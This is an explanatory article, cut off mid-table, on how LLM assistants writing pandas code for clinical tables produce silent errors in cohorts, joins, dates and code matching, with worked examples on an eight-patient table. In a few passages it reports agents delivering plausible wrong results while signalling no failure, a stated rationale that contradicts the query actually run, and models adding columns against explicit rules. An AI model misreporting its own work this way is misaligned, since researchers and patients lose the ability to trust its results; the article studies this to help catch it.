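# Evaluating LLM assistants for clinical data analysis: correctness, reproducibility and silent errors in generated pandas code

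## What an LLM assistant does with a clinical table, and why its errors can go unseen

Large language models (LLMs) learn from very large bodies of text to produce more text, including program code. Medical researchers use them to write code that prepares and describes tables of patient data. An LLM assistant is an LLM used this way, whether it only shows the code, also runs it, or carries out a long series of steps on its own. Evaluating an assistant means giving it analysis tasks with known answers and measuring how often its results are right, how often they are wrong with no sign of trouble, and whether they stay the same when someone asks again.

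Researchers have only recently begun using LLMs to analyse clinical data. In *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review of work up to May 2025, Gong, Bang and Shin (2026) cite surveys in which 69.5% of mental health researchers had used LLMs, but fewer than 15% had used them for complex tasks such as data analysis or study design. Some large organisations have since begun using them regularly. Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues report in *ASCENT* (2026) that 36 people at the drug company Bayer made 13,002 calls to one such system between 12 July and 21 September 2026.

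### The table and the documents that explain it

Clinical data usually reach a researcher as a table, with a row for each patient, visit or test. The main Python library for working with such tables is pandas, which stores them as objects called DataFrames. The pandas tutorial compares a DataFrame to a spreadsheet, with labelled columns that can each hold their own type of data, such as numbers or text. But while a spreadsheet user sees the cells while working, a pandas user can change a whole column or discard half the rows in a table of 100,000 visits with one line of code, without seeing the rows affected.

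Preprocessing covers everything an analyst does to the raw data before analysis, including selecting patients, joining tables, recoding values and handling missing entries. One product is the cohort, the set of patients (or eyes, visits or admissions) that meets the study's entry rules. Exploratory analysis is the counting, summarising, cross-tabulating and plotting that shows what the data contain. Both require decisions that researchers cannot make from the table alone, so they rely on two documents. The data dictionary defines each column and code. The statistical analysis plan (SAP) fixes the cohort, variables and methods before anyone runs the analysis.

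A made-up table of eight patients is enough to show how much depends on those documents.

| id | age | hba1c | diagnosis | smoker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P01 | 64 | 7.2 | E11.9 | yes |
| P02 | 65 | 8.1 | E11.65 | |
| P03 | 71 | <4.0 | I10 | no |
| P04 | | 7.5 | E11.9 | no |
| P05 | 65 | 6.4 | E10.9 | yes |
| P06 | 80 | 9.3 | E11.21 | no |
| P07 | 69 | 0 | E11.9 | yes |
| P08 | 72 | 6.9 | Z83.3 | no |

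HbA1c is a blood test, here in per cent, that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. The entry "<4.0" means that the result was below the lowest value the laboratory could report. The diagnosis column holds codes from ICD-10, an international system for classifying diseases. Codes starting with E11 mean type 2 diabetes, with further digits for complications. E10 is type 1 diabetes, I10 is high blood pressure, and Z83.3 is a family history of diabetes, not a diagnosis in the patient. In the data dictionary, an HbA1c of 0 is a placeholder code meaning "test not done", not a measurement.

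The question is how many patients aged 65 or over have type 2 diabetes, and what their mean HbA1c is. Five patients have an E11 code. P01 is under 65, and P04 has no recorded age, so P04 can't be confirmed as 65 or over. That leaves P02, P06 and P07. P07 never had the test, so the mean is calculated from the other two patients' values, 8.1 and 9.3. The correct answer is 3 patients and a mean HbA1c of 8.7.

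In pandas, with the table in a DataFrame named `df`, a correct script can be this short:

```python
older  = df["age"] >= 65
type2  = df["diagnosis"].str.startswith("E11")
cohort = df[older & type2]
hba1c  = pd.to_numeric(cohort["hba1c"]).replace(0, float("nan"))
print(len(cohort), hba1c.count(), hba1c.mean())
```

The first two lines mark every row as true or false, and the third keeps the rows where both marks are true. The fourth turns the HbA1c entries into numbers and the zeros into missing values, which pandas leaves out of an average. The last line prints the number of patients, the number with a measurement, and the mean. Nothing in the table shows that `0` means a missing value, so the analyst has to get that from the dictionary.

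### Three ways of using an assistant

Current products differ in how much of this work they take over. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared three modes of Anthropic's assistant Claude on eye-clinic records. In Chat mode, the assistant shows the code and the researcher runs it. In Code mode, it writes files and runs R or Python scripts on the researcher's computer. In Cowork mode, it has the most autonomy and may choose the programming language and the analytical strategy.

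The modes also differ in who sees the intermediate results. A researcher who pastes code into a notebook sees every error message and can check the row counts. An assistant that runs its own code reads the error messages itself, rewrites the script and tries again. An agent, which is an assistant that plans, acts, examines the result and continues, may do this many times before a person reads anything. In tests of the Bayer system, agents averaged between 3.5 and 22.8 tool calls per question, depending on the model and the set-up.

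That autonomy can help, because an agent can list the values in a column before it filters on them. Ziletti and colleagues found that capable models did better as agents than a fixed sequence of steps with no chance to revise. But the researcher then judges the work mostly by its final output, so whether they notice an error depends largely on what the wrong output looks like.

### Crashes, absurd results and silent errors

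Suppose an assistant gets the eight-patient table, and its first script tries to compute the mean of the HbA1c column. Pandas has read the whole column as text because one entry is "<4.0", so the calculation stops with an error message. A crash like this takes some time to fix, but it produces no wrong result that could be published.

Another script looks for patients whose diagnosis code equals "E11" exactly. Every E11 code in the table has further digits, so the script runs to the end and counts no patients. Anyone who knows that the table contains people with type 2 diabetes will see that the count is wrong. At Bayer, Ziletti and colleagues often traced implausible zeros and near-perfect matches to a wrong table, vocabulary, unit or level of counting.

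A script might convert the column to numbers and select the right patients, but leave the zero in. It would then average 8.1, 9.3 and 0, and return 3 patients with a mean of 5.8. This is a silent error, a mistake in code that runs without an error message and returns a plausible but wrong result. The count is right, and 5.8% is an ordinary HbA1c reading, though a diabetes specialist might wonder at such good blood sugar control in this group. In a large table where one test in twenty had not taken place, the same mistake would lower a true mean of 8.7 to about 8.3, which would not look unusual even to a specialist.

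At least one kind of agent appears to fail silently more often than not. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which an agent, DS-STAR, scored zero on general (not clinical) data-analysis tasks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure, even though DS-STAR repeatedly checks its own plans and results. In one example, the agent was asked to set two top-five rankings side by side. It combined them without a rule for pairing the entries, so each entry in one ranking was joined to every entry in the other, and it returned a well-formed table of 25 rows.

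Repeated self-repair removes crashes but leaves silent errors in place, because an agent uses error messages to find what to fix and a silent error produces none. Repair can also create silent errors. The quickest fix for the crash over "<4.0" is to force the column into numbers, and a script that does only that gives 5.8.

A researcher also can't rely on the explanation that comes with the number. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a case where trial accounts were excluded according to the written rationale but included in the query that ran. In its clinical example, an agent defines a cohort by visit dates when it should have used diagnosis dates. Both columns hold valid dates and give a cohort of believable size.

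### Why clinical tables favour silent errors

Numbers used as codes cause some of these errors. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, had small LLMs prepare variables from a British study that has followed young people since the age of 14. One model, Ministral 3 14B, labelled a set of missing incomes "1" instead of "-1". The script ran without warnings and the variable looked well formed. In a regression on the resulting data, the coefficient linking paid work at age 19 to income at 32 changed from −38.64 to +10.60 pounds. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with a dataset prepared by experienced researchers revealed the mistake.

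Missing entries are common in clinical data and can mean different things. A patient without a recorded diagnosis may not have the disease, or may never have seen a doctor about it. When few patients have a value in a column, the average describes only those patients but appears to describe the whole cohort, a problem Ziletti and colleagues saw in real use. Standard overview tools do not always help. By default, the pandas function `describe()` summarises only a table's numerical columns. On the eight-patient table, it would report age but omit HbA1c, the variable of interest, because a "<" sign in one laboratory entry makes pandas treat the column as text.

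Repeated records are another source of error. A patient with a chronic illness has many visits, and a single hospital stay can generate many bills. Code that counts rows returns a valid number whether the rows stand for patients, stays or bills. One failure the Bayer team observed was counting individual billing records instead of distinct hospitalisations. A table can also mix units. If some laboratories report glucose in mg/dL and others in mmol/L, a search for values above 250 will run without an error but miss every severe case reported in mmol/L, because 250 mg/dL is about 14 mmol/L.

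In all of these cases, the rule that would expose the mistake is outside the table, in a data dictionary, an analysis plan or a clinician's knowledge. Python can detect that a column does not exist, but not that a zero stands for a test that never took place. Ziletti and colleagues conclude from their users' experience that "the errors that matter are silent", and that clinical plausibility became their working test of a result because successful execution was no longer informative.

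### Correct, reproducible and consistent are different things

An evaluation has to distinguish four properties. Completion means that the code ran to the end and produced the requested output, which by definition can happen despite a silent error. Correctness means that the output is right according to a stated rule or a reference analysis, a checked human analysis used as the standard. Computational reproducibility means that the same code on the same data gives the same result. Consistency across runs is how often repeating the same request gives the same result, which can vary because the assistant may write new code each time.

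None of the last three guarantees another. For example, a script with `age > 65` in place of `age >= 65` leaves out P02 and counts two patients every time anyone runs it. The result is fully computationally reproducible but wrong. If fresh requests to the same assistant mostly return three, the result is not consistent either.

Suppose instead that the table holds dates of birth and the study defines age as age on the day of the blood test, but an assistant writes a script that calculates age from today's date. Before P01's 65th birthday, the script correctly counts three patients. Afterwards, it counts four with the same code and data, so the correct answer was not reproducible. That answer need not have been consistent either, since other requests made before the birthday could have produced different mistakes and counts. If ten new requests after the birthday all produce scripts that use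 today's date, all ten will return four, which is consistent but wrong and not reproducible over time.

Separate runs can agree on a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues found the same boundary error in the cohort across six independent sessions. Results can also vary between runs. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models the same task on Canadian public appointment records, ten times for each combination of model, prompt style and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), for a total of 480 attempts. Identical settings led to different estimates, even at temperature zero. Overall, the regression slopes varied in size and sign, though most attempts agreed with the human analysis that there was no statistically significant relationship. The differences arose mainly in preprocessing, where the instructions left open how to sort records,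 treat missing values and decide which rows to include.

Cui and Alexander add that a result that differs from the human one is not necessarily wrong, because several analyses may be defensible. More generally, a count of "older patients with diabetes" has no single right answer until the terms are defined, for example as patients aged 65 or over with a code starting E11, excluding those of unknown age.

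### Limits on sending patient records to a model

The best-known assistants run on their vendors' computers, so uploading a table gives it to another company. Many data agreements forbid this. PhysioNet, which distributes the widely used MIMIC hospital records, prohibits users from sharing access with third parties, including through online platforms or APIs (the channels through which programs exchange data). PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends running models on the researcher's own machines. It allows cloud services only if the researcher can verify that the vendor will not keep the data, train models on it or let employees review it.

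Other data holders have similar rules. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* bars researchers from feeding participant-level data, directly or indirectly, into publicly available generative models. The US National Institutes of Health's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) prohibits the use of public AI tools with genomic data from NIH controlled-access repositories or with data derived from it. The UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) allows users to seek permission for online data tools case by case. Personal data in the service's most restricted tier stay inside a secure environment, and users cannot download or copy them.

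The remaining options, according to Nixon and colleagues, are to run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) locally, show a cloud model only the metadata or a synthetic version of the table, or use a secure cloud that the data holder has approved. Dementia Researcher's *AI for Data Analysis* (2026), a guide for early-career scientists, recommends a version of the second option, in which the assistant writes and tests its code on dummy data and the researcher then runs it on the real records. This protects the patients, but the dummy table has to be as untidy as the real one. Otherwise, the code may never be tested on values such as "<4.0" or a zero that means "not done".

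These rules also mean that a team has to evaluate the assistant its data agreement allows. A high score for a vendor's strongest cloud model on public data is weak evidence about the smaller model that a hospital can run on its own server.

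## Errors that change which patients are counted

An error in the cohort carries over into every count, mean and percentage calculated from it. Pandas can add, lose or duplicate rows without an error message, usually because of a default setting or a blank cell that the programmer overlooked. The examples below use pandas 3.1.0, whose changes are listed in *What's new in 3.1.0 (October 22, 2026)* (2026). The correct answer for the eight-patient table was 3 patients (P02, P06 and P07) with a mean HbA1c of 8.7. The first examples each change one step of the script that gave this answer and keep everything else, including the line that turns zeros into missing values.

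### Boundaries and blank cells

The smallest mistake is a missing equals sign:

```python
older = df["age"] > 65
```

This leaves out P02, as before. P07 has no measurement, so the mean for the remaining 2 patients is P06's value alone, 9.3. In a real cohort, the mistake removes everyone in a single year of age, which rarely makes the total look strange. The youngest age in the cohort reveals the mistake, because a group that should start at 65 starts at 66 or later. In the eye-clinic study by Wu and colleagues, a wrong inequality removed 184 eyes from the cohort.

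Study protocols often state whom to leave out, and a script that follows such wording keeps everyone who is "not under 65":

```python
older = ~(df["age"] < 65)
```

The `~` swaps true and false, so for any patient with a recorded age this is the same as `age >= 65`. P04's age is blank. In an ordinary numeric column, pandas stores a blank as `NaN` ("not a number"), and according to pandas' *Working with missing data*, comparisons with `NaN` return false. "Under 65" is therefore false for P04, the `~` turns that into true, and P04 joins the cohort. The script returns 4 patients with a mean of 8.3. Running `cohort["age"].isna().sum()` would reveal the error by counting the patients in the cohort whose age is blank.

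Pandas also has nullable column types, which mark a blank as `NA` and treat it as an unknown value. If the script first converts the column with `df["age"].astype("Int64")`, both "under 65" and "not under 65" are unknown for P04. P04 has an E11 code, but "unknown and true" is still unknown. The filter treats unknown as false, so it excludes P04 and the count is 3. Pandas uses nullable types only when the code specifies them, so the same filter on ages read from a CSV file would normally give 4.

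With either type, `age >= 65` and `age < 65` both exclude P04, so two groups meant to cover all 8 patients contain only 7. The pandas 1.0.1 documentation page *Nullable Boolean Data Type* shows that filtering with unknown entries raised an error, so the analyst had to decide how to handle them. Later versions drop those rows without a message. Version 3.1.0 offers the error again as an option, `filter(cond=..., na="raise")`. This option helps only with nullable columns, because a comparison on an ordinary column returns only true or false, even where the value is missing.

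Comparisons with `NaN` are false, except for `!=`, which is true. A filter for non-smokers written as `cohort["smoker"] != "yes"` therefore returns P02 and P06, although nobody recorded whether P02 smokes. Filtering with `cohort["smoker"] == "no"` returns only P06, so the correct count is 1.

Some scripts remove the blanks before doing anything else:

```python
df = df.dropna()
```

By default, `dropna()` deletes every row with a blank in any column. It deletes P04 for a missing age, which does no harm here, but it also deletes P02 for a blank under `smoker`, which is irrelevant to the question. The result is 2 patients with a mean of 9.3, the same as with the strict inequality, so you can't tell from the final output which mistake occurred. Counting the rows before and after the `dropna()` line distinguishes the two, because the count falls from 8 to 6. If the script had already turned P07's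 zero into a blank, `dropna()` would have deleted P07 as well and left a single patient in the result. Writing `dropna(subset=["age"])` limits the check to the age column.

Dropping every row that contains a blank removes more rows as the number of columns grows. If each of 20 columns is blank in 5% of rows, independently of the others, only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the rows remain. In real records, blanks tend to cluster in the same patients, so more rows remain. But the remaining patients may then differ from those dropped, for example because people who rarely see a doctor have sparser records.

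### Joins that duplicate or lose patients

A join combines two tables by matching values in a shared column, called the key. Suppose a medication table has one row per prescription, with three rows for P06 and one each for P02 and P07.

```python
joined = cohort.merge(meds, on="id")
```

Pandas returns a row for every matching pair, which makes 5 rows. P06's value now enters the mean three times and P02's once, so the mean is (3 × 9.3 + 8.1) / 4 = 9.0. A script that counts rows will report 5 patients, while `joined["id"].nunique()` counts distinct patients and still gives 3, so a difference between the two counts is a sign of this error. In a large table, the error also tends to bias results in one direction, because patients with many prescriptions are counted more times and are often sicker.

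A left join keeps every row of the first table but can also add rows, though analysts sometimes assume the number of rows stays the same. In one example in pandas' *Merge, join, concatenate and compare*, a left join of a four-row table returns five rows. When the key repeats in both tables, pandas returns every combination of matching rows, so a patient with four visits and three prescriptions gets 12 rows. Adding `validate="one_to_one"` makes pandas stop with an error if a key repeats in either table.

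Joins can also lose patients. By default, `merge()` does an inner join, which keeps only keys that appear in both tables. If P06 has two prescriptions, P07 has one, and P02 has none, and so has no row, the same line of code now returns 3 rows, the number of patients in the correct cohort. But P02 is missing, P06 appears twice, and the mean is 9.3. A check on the row count would pass, but counting distinct patients would give 2 and reveal the error.

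An inner join is particularly misleading when the absence of a row is itself information. Using this join to calculate the share of the cohort that takes medication would give 100% instead of the correct two out of three, because it removes everyone who takes none. With `how="left"`, P02 stays in the table with blanks in the medication columns. Pandas can also label each row by where its key occurred (`indicator=True`) or list only the patients without a match (`how="left_anti"`).

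Blank keys cause a rarer problem. When pandas joins two tables, it matches blank keys with each other, whereas the database language SQL normally leaves them unmatched. If a script links patients to laboratory results by insurance number, and two patients and three results have no number, pandas creates six rows, in which both patients receive all three results. A correct SQL query may therefore become incorrect when a person or an assistant translates it into pandas line by line. The sign of this error is a blank in the key column of the joined table.

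The key can also be wrong. If the code does not name one, as in `visits.merge(meds)`, pandas joins on every column name that the two tables share. When both have columns called `id` and `date`, the result contains only prescriptions dated on the day of a visit. Each of these prescriptions is matched to the right patient, but most of the prescriptions may be missing. A sharp fall in the number of rows is a sign of this error, though an analyst who does not know how many matches to expect could easily overlook it.

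### Grouping, duplicates and dates

Grouping is the usual way to compare patients in an exploratory analysis:

```python
cohort.groupby("smoker").size()
```

By default, `groupby()` drops rows with a blank in the grouping column. On the correct cohort of three, the line returns one smoker and one non-smoker and leaves out P02. A percentage calculated from this output would show that 50% of the patients smoke, although the smoking status of one of the three is unknown. With two grouping columns, a blank in either removes the row. The groups then add up to less than the cohort, which is easier to see in a table with a total than in a bar chart. Setting `dropna=False` keeps the blanks as a separate group.

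The function for removing duplicates has a different weakness. Suppose a table of visits lists an HbA1c of 7.9 for patient P06 in February and 9.3 in August.

```python
one_each = visits.drop_duplicates(subset="id")
```

pandas keeps the first row it finds for each patient and deletes the rest, without looking at dates. If the file lists recent visits first, P06 keeps the 9.3 and the cohort mean is 8.7. If it lists old visits first, P06 keeps the 7.9 and the mean is 8.0. The count is 3 both times. Either visit could be the right one, depending on the analysis plan, but here the order of the file makes the choice. Shuffling the rows and running the script again would expose the problem, as would reading the code and finding no `sort_values()` before the line.

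Leaving out `subset` creates the opposite error. Pandas then deletes only rows that match in every column, so both of P06's visits stay. If someone has removed the patient identifiers for privacy, two different people with the same age, code and test result look like duplicates, and pandas deletes one of their rows.

Visit dates determine which patients fall inside a study period, and many countries write the day before the month. By default, pandas reads the month first, so it parses "10/11/12" as 11 October 2012 unless the code sets `dayfirst=True`. Suppose the cohort's visits were on 5 August (P02), 8 September (P06) and 9 July (P07) 2025, all written day first, and the study includes visits from 1 July.

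```python
visits["date"] = pd.to_datetime(visits["date"])
recent = visits[visits["date"] >= "2025-07-01"]
```

Pandas turns the dates into 8 May, 9 August and 7 September. P02 now falls before the study period, which leaves 2 patients with a mean of 9.3. P06 and P07 remain in the cohort with the wrong dates, so any waiting times or follow-up calculated from them would also be wrong.

Older versions of pandas could read some dates in a column as month-first and others as day-first. *PDEP-4*, a pandas design proposal to end this, gives an example in which "12-01-2000" becomes 1 December and "13-01-2000" becomes 13 January, with no warning. Since version 2.0, pandas has inferred one format from the first non-blank date in the column and applied it to the rest. If that date is "25/08/2025", pandas correctly reads the column as day-first. If it is "05/08/2025", pandas reads the dates as month-first,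 and a later "25/08/2025" stops the script with an error.

Setting `errors="coerce"` suppresses the useful error that pandas raises when it cannot read a date. Pandas turns each unreadable date into a blank instead, and the next filter on dates drops those rows. In a column with one day-first date for each day of a non-leap year, starting on 1 January, pandas would turn 221 of the 365 dates into blanks and swap day and month in 132. It would read only 12 correctly, those such as 4 April where the two numbers are equal. Two signs of this problem are a jump in the number of blanks and surviving dates that all fall within the first twelve days of a month. Stating the format with `format="%d/%m/%Y"` stops pandas from guessing it.

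### Steps in the wrong order, and existing cases counted as new

Filters that test one row at a time can run in any order. Selecting patients aged 65 or over and then those with an E11 code gives the same cohort as the reverse order. Order matters once a step compares rows, for instance to find a patient's first visit or highest reading. If a study is limited to patients whose first HbA1c of the year was 9 or more, P06 does not qualify, because the February value was 7.9. A script that first keeps readings of 9 or more and then takes each patient's earliest will include P06 because of the August value.

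The same mistake can cause code to count existing cases as new ones. Suppose we want to know how many patients were newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes in 2025, and the table `dx` has a row for each time a doctor recorded that diagnosis. Doctors first diagnosed P06 in 2011, P02 in 2019 and P07 in March 2025, and recorded the code again for all three later in 2025.

```python
in_2025 = dx[dx["date"] >= "2025-01-01"]
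new = in_2025.sort_values("date").drop_duplicates(subset="id")
```

This returns 3 patients because the script deletes the pre-2025 diagnoses before finding each patient's first one. Finding the first diagnosis in the whole table and then keeping those from 2025 returns only P07.

Even the right order may not be enough. If P07 joined the health plan in February 2025, the March entry might only be the first time this plan's doctors recorded an old diagnosis. Epidemiologists therefore require a period of earlier records without the disease, called a washout. Ziletti and colleagues test their system at Bayer on this with a question about new cases of gout among adults enrolled for at least a year. A pandas script without a washout runs normally but gives a rate that is too high. One sign of this error is a burst of "new" cases in the first months of the data or soon after patients enrol, when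 old diagnoses appear for the first time.

### Denominators and admissions

A script can select the right patients but still use the wrong denominator, for example when calculating the share of tested patients with an HbA1c above 8.5.

```python
(hba1c > 8.5).mean()
```

P02 is below the limit, P06 is above it, and P07 never had the test. Because a comparison with a blank is false, pandas counts P07 as below the limit and reports that one third of patients are above it, when the share among patients with a measurement is one half. Pandas skips blanks when it averages the measurements, but here the comparison has already turned the blank into False. Printing the number of measurements next to the percentage shows that the denominator should be 2, not 3.

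Other denominators depend on medical knowledge. One of Ziletti and colleagues' questions is about the cervical cancer screening rate among adult women. Women who no longer have a cervix, for example after a total hysterectomy, do not need routine screening and should not be in the denominator. If 630 of 1,000 women had been screened and 100 of the remaining 370 had no cervix, the rate would be 630 out of 900, or 70%, but a script that divides by all 1,000 women would return 63%. No pandas option would correct this, and the output would not look wrong. To exclude these women, the script has to search their earlier diagnoses and procedures, which are often in another table.

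Counting bills as admissions, an error the Bayer team observed, can inflate an admission rate several times. If P06 had one hospital stay with five bills and P07 had one stay with two, then `len(bills)` returns 7 and `bills["stay_id"].nunique()` returns 2. Using the first count gives 3.5 admissions per patient instead of 1. That rate might look suspicious for two people with diabetes, but it could easily go unnoticed in a cohort of people on dialysis or chemotherapy, who go to hospital often. If the data have no identifier for a stay, the analyst has to build one from patients and dates and decide whether a transfer between hospitals starts a new stay.

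### Why assistants write such code

One possible cause of these errors is that models reproduce common code from their training data where a clinical table needs something more careful. Lines such as `df.dropna()` and `merge(..., on="id")` are short and common, and tutorials often apply them to tidy tables with one row per subject. This explanation is conjecture. It fits Wu and colleagues' finding that six independent sessions made the same boundary error, but a misleading phrase in the instructions could have had the same effect. Cui and Alexander found that models handled rows differently from one run to the next, which does not look like the repetition of a learned pattern.

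There is better evidence that vague requests cause errors. In *Generating Data Engineering Code Using LLMs*, Yang, Maciszewski and colleagues had three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write pandas code for data-preparation tasks with several steps, then classified the errors. Ambiguity in the request was the leading cause of code that ran but gave the wrong output, at 40.74% of such cases. The models are now old, the tasks were not clinical, and about 45% of the requests in one of the test's two sources were deliberately underspecified. The exact percentage is therefore a poor guide to a hospital's requests, but ambiguity can cause errors there in the same way. "Patients over 65" literally means `age > 65`, and an assistant that writes this has made an error only if the study meant to include people aged exactly 65. "New cases in 2025" leaves out the washout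 period, and "one visit per patient" does not specify which visit.

An assistant may also write code for rows it has not seen. Yang and colleagues showed their models the first ten rows of each table, which is a sensible way to save space. But if 1% of patients have no recorded age, and the blanks are scattered at random, the first ten rows will contain none of them about 90% of the time. A patient with three prescriptions may also appear only once in the sample. Such a sample would give the model no sign that a filter or join needs special care. Yang and colleagues did not compare samples of different sizes, so it is unknown how many errors arise this way.

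An agent can inspect the whole table but may not do so unless prompted. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tested whether agents mention hidden problems, including sources that silently drop out and results that cover only part of the data. With an ordinary set-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned about 74% of the relevant problems. With a fixed routine of planning, running, verifying and resolving that included questions about such problems, it mentioned about 90%, and its mean task score rose by roughly a quarter. They attribute the improvement mainly to the planning stage and to fewer failures in submitting the answer. Retrying after self-criticism accounted for only about 6% of the improvement.

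This suggests that the model could have found some silent errors but missed them because nothing in the agent's instructions made it look for them. The evidence is indirect for clinical work because the datasets covered subjects such as river levels, share prices and food inspections. Also, a program scored the warnings by searching for keywords, so an agent could get credit for mentioning a problem in general terms. Ziletti and colleagues' finding that agents did better than a fixed sequence of steps is consistent with this explanation, but their agents could revise their queries as well as inspect the data, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

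Giving an agent more documentation does not always help. In Chen and Arifuzzaman's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed a task that required merging several sources when it had only the raw files. With the documentation added, it ran out of steps before it could submit a valid answer. This was one run of one task, and on another task the documentation coincided with a recovery from failure. But a rule in the data dictionary can prevent cohort errors only if the agent finds it and applies it in the code.

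## Errors that change columns and values: dropped columns, text patterns, types and codes

Code can keep every row of a table and still return a wrong answer if it loses a column or misreads the cell values. Comparing row counts often doesn't reveal these errors, which appear in the column names and values. The examples continue with the eight-patient table, where the correct answer is 3 patients aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes and a mean HbA1c of 8.7.

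### Columns that disappear

An exploratory analysis often starts by picking out the numeric columns, for instance to correlate them:

```python
numbers = df.select_dtypes(include="number")
```

According to the pandas documentation, this function selects columns by the type in which pandas stores them. Pandas stores HbA1c as text because of the one entry "<4.0", so the result contains only age. The missing column is easy to notice in a table of five columns, but if the table held 40 laboratory tests, the output would have 39 and look complete. A column that codes sex as 1 and 2 counts as numeric and stays. Running `set(df.columns) - set(numbers.columns)` lists the dropped columns.

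Text columns have had a similar problem since pandas 3.0, which gave text its own type, `str`. Older scripts find text columns by testing whether the type is "object", but according to the pandas migration guide, this test now returns false. A loop that uses the test to strip stray spaces from text columns will skip them all without an error, so "yes" and "yes " remain different answers. Much of the pandas code in models' training data predates version 3.0, so assistants may well keep writing the old test.

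Many cleaning scripts also drop columns with too many blanks:

```python
df["hba1c"] = pd.to_numeric(df["hba1c"], errors="coerce").replace(0, float("nan"))
df = df.loc[:, df.isna().mean() <= 0.2]
```

The first line turns both "<4.0" and the zero into blanks, which leaves HbA1c 25% blank. The second line keeps only columns with at most 20% blanks, so it drops HbA1c. Without the first line, the column would have had no blanks and would have been kept, so correct handling of the placeholder helped to cause the loss. A script that later uses `df["hba1c"]` will crash, but one that summarises whatever columns remain will run normally and leave out the variable of interest. The risk is high in hospital data because doctors order some of the most informative tests only for patients they are worried about, so those columns are mostly blank.

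Joins rename columns. Suppose another table holds the results of the cohort's second HbA1c tests, six months later (7.4, 8.0 and 7.1), in a column also called `hba1c`.

```python
both = cohort.merge(followup, on="id")
```

By default, pandas adds `_x` to the name from the left table and `_y` to the name from the right, so `both` has no column called `hba1c`. The next line that uses `hba1c` crashes, and an agent repairing the crash has to choose one of the two columns. If it chooses `hba1c_y`, the script returns the follow-up result, 3 patients with a mean of 7.5, under a baseline label. Any column name ending in `_x` or `_y` is a reason to check which table the column came from. Setting `suffixes=("_baseline", "_followup")` avoids the confusion.

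When a file itself has two columns with the same heading, such as `hba1c`, pandas loads it without an error. `read_csv()` leaves the first heading unchanged and renames the second to `hba1c.1`, so a script that selects `hba1c` gets the first column, regardless of which test it contains.

An assistant can also lose columns by building a new table:

```python
clean = df.groupby("id", as_index=False).agg({"age": "first", "hba1c": "max"})
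```

This keeps only the three named columns and drops diagnosis and smoking. If the assistant saves the result as the "cleaned" file and a later session starts from that file, nothing in it shows that anyone recorded smoking. Comparing the column lists of the raw and cleaned files would reveal the missing columns.

There is little direct evidence on how often assistants drop columns. Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025), in *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, counted a related mistake, which was adding columns when the rules forbade it. They planted three systematic errors in each of three public tables (Titanic passengers, meat consumption and hotel bookings) and asked four models to repair them. The models could run Python code and submit a cleaned table as often as they liked, within a limit on the total text used. The researchers trained a fixed classifier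 on each submission and gave the model the classifier's score on clean data. A program rejected tables that broke the rules. Added columns invalidated 8.84% of submissions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.87% from GPT-4o, 5.05% from Gemini 2.0 Flash and none from o3-mini.

Those figures show that the models sometimes changed a table's structure against explicit instructions. They don't measure column loss, because the rules allowed models to drop columns. All four models date from 2024 or January 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. An ordinary project, though, has no automatic column check unless someone writes one.

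### Patterns that match the wrong text

The correct script selected type 2 diabetes with `startswith("E11")`. Assistants often use a regular expression instead, a compact notation for describing text. A few symbols are enough for the examples here:

- `.` matches any single character, and `\.` matches an actual dot.
- `^` marks the start of the text and `$` the end.
- `|` means "or".
- `\b` marks the edge of a word.

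By default, the pandas function `str.contains()` treats its input as a regular expression, looks for it anywhere in the text, and distinguishes upper from lower case. A pattern that is one character too short is enough to change the cohort:

```python
type2 = df["diagnosis"].str.contains("E1")
```

This also matches P05, who has type 1 diabetes (E10.9), so the result is 4 patients with a mean of 7.93. In a larger table it would also match people with codes under E16, which includes low blood sugar in people without diabetes. Listing the selected cohort's codes with `value_counts()` shows the wrong matches.

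The dot in ICD codes causes a less obvious error. Many billing files, and the MIMIC hospital records, store the codes without it, so E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications) becomes `E119`. The pattern `"E11.9"` needs a character between `E11` and `9`, so it misses `E119` but matches `E1129`, `E1149` and `E1159`, the codes for complications of the kidneys, nerves and circulation. A search for patients without complications would return only patients who have them. The count would be above zero and every code would start with E11, so an analyst would have to read the codes in full to notice. Removing dots from both the codes and the pattern before matching, and adding `^` and `$` to the pattern, prevents this.

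Leaving out `^` matters more in older American records, which use ICD-9, where the code for diabetes is 250. In a column without dots, `"250"` also matches `36250`, a code for the eye disease macular degeneration. Searching drug names for "statin" finds cholesterol drugs such as atorvastatin, but also nystatin, which treats fungal infections. Both names end in "statin", so an anchor can't separate them and the analyst needs a list of drugs.

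In `"diabetes|\bDM\b"`, Python reads `\b` as a backspace character unless the letter `r` comes before the opening quotation mark. Without the `r`, the pattern misses the abbreviation DM but still matches "diabetes", so the search returns a plausible number of patients. Removing `\b` doesn't fix a case-insensitive search, because "DM" would then match the "dm" in "admitted".

Versions of pandas also differ in how they handle blank cells. With the older way of storing text, `str.contains()` returned a missing value for a blank, and using the result as a filter raised an error. With the new text type, it returns false, so a line that uses `~` to select everyone whose notes do *not* mention diabetes now includes patients who have no notes.

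### Scoring a pattern on labelled notes

Free text is harder than codes, because a note can mention a disease the patient does not have. The only way to know how well a pattern works is to have someone who understands the notes label a sample, then compare. Here are eight invented notes with a clinician's labels:

| note | text | diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Type 2 diabetes, on metformin | yes |
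| N2 | No history of diabetes | no |
| N3 | Mother has diabetes | no |
| N4 | T2DM, diet controlled | yes |
| N5 | Diabetes since 2011, no history of stroke | yes |
| N6 | Admitted with chest pain | no |
| N7 | Diabetic retinopathy, both eyes | yes |
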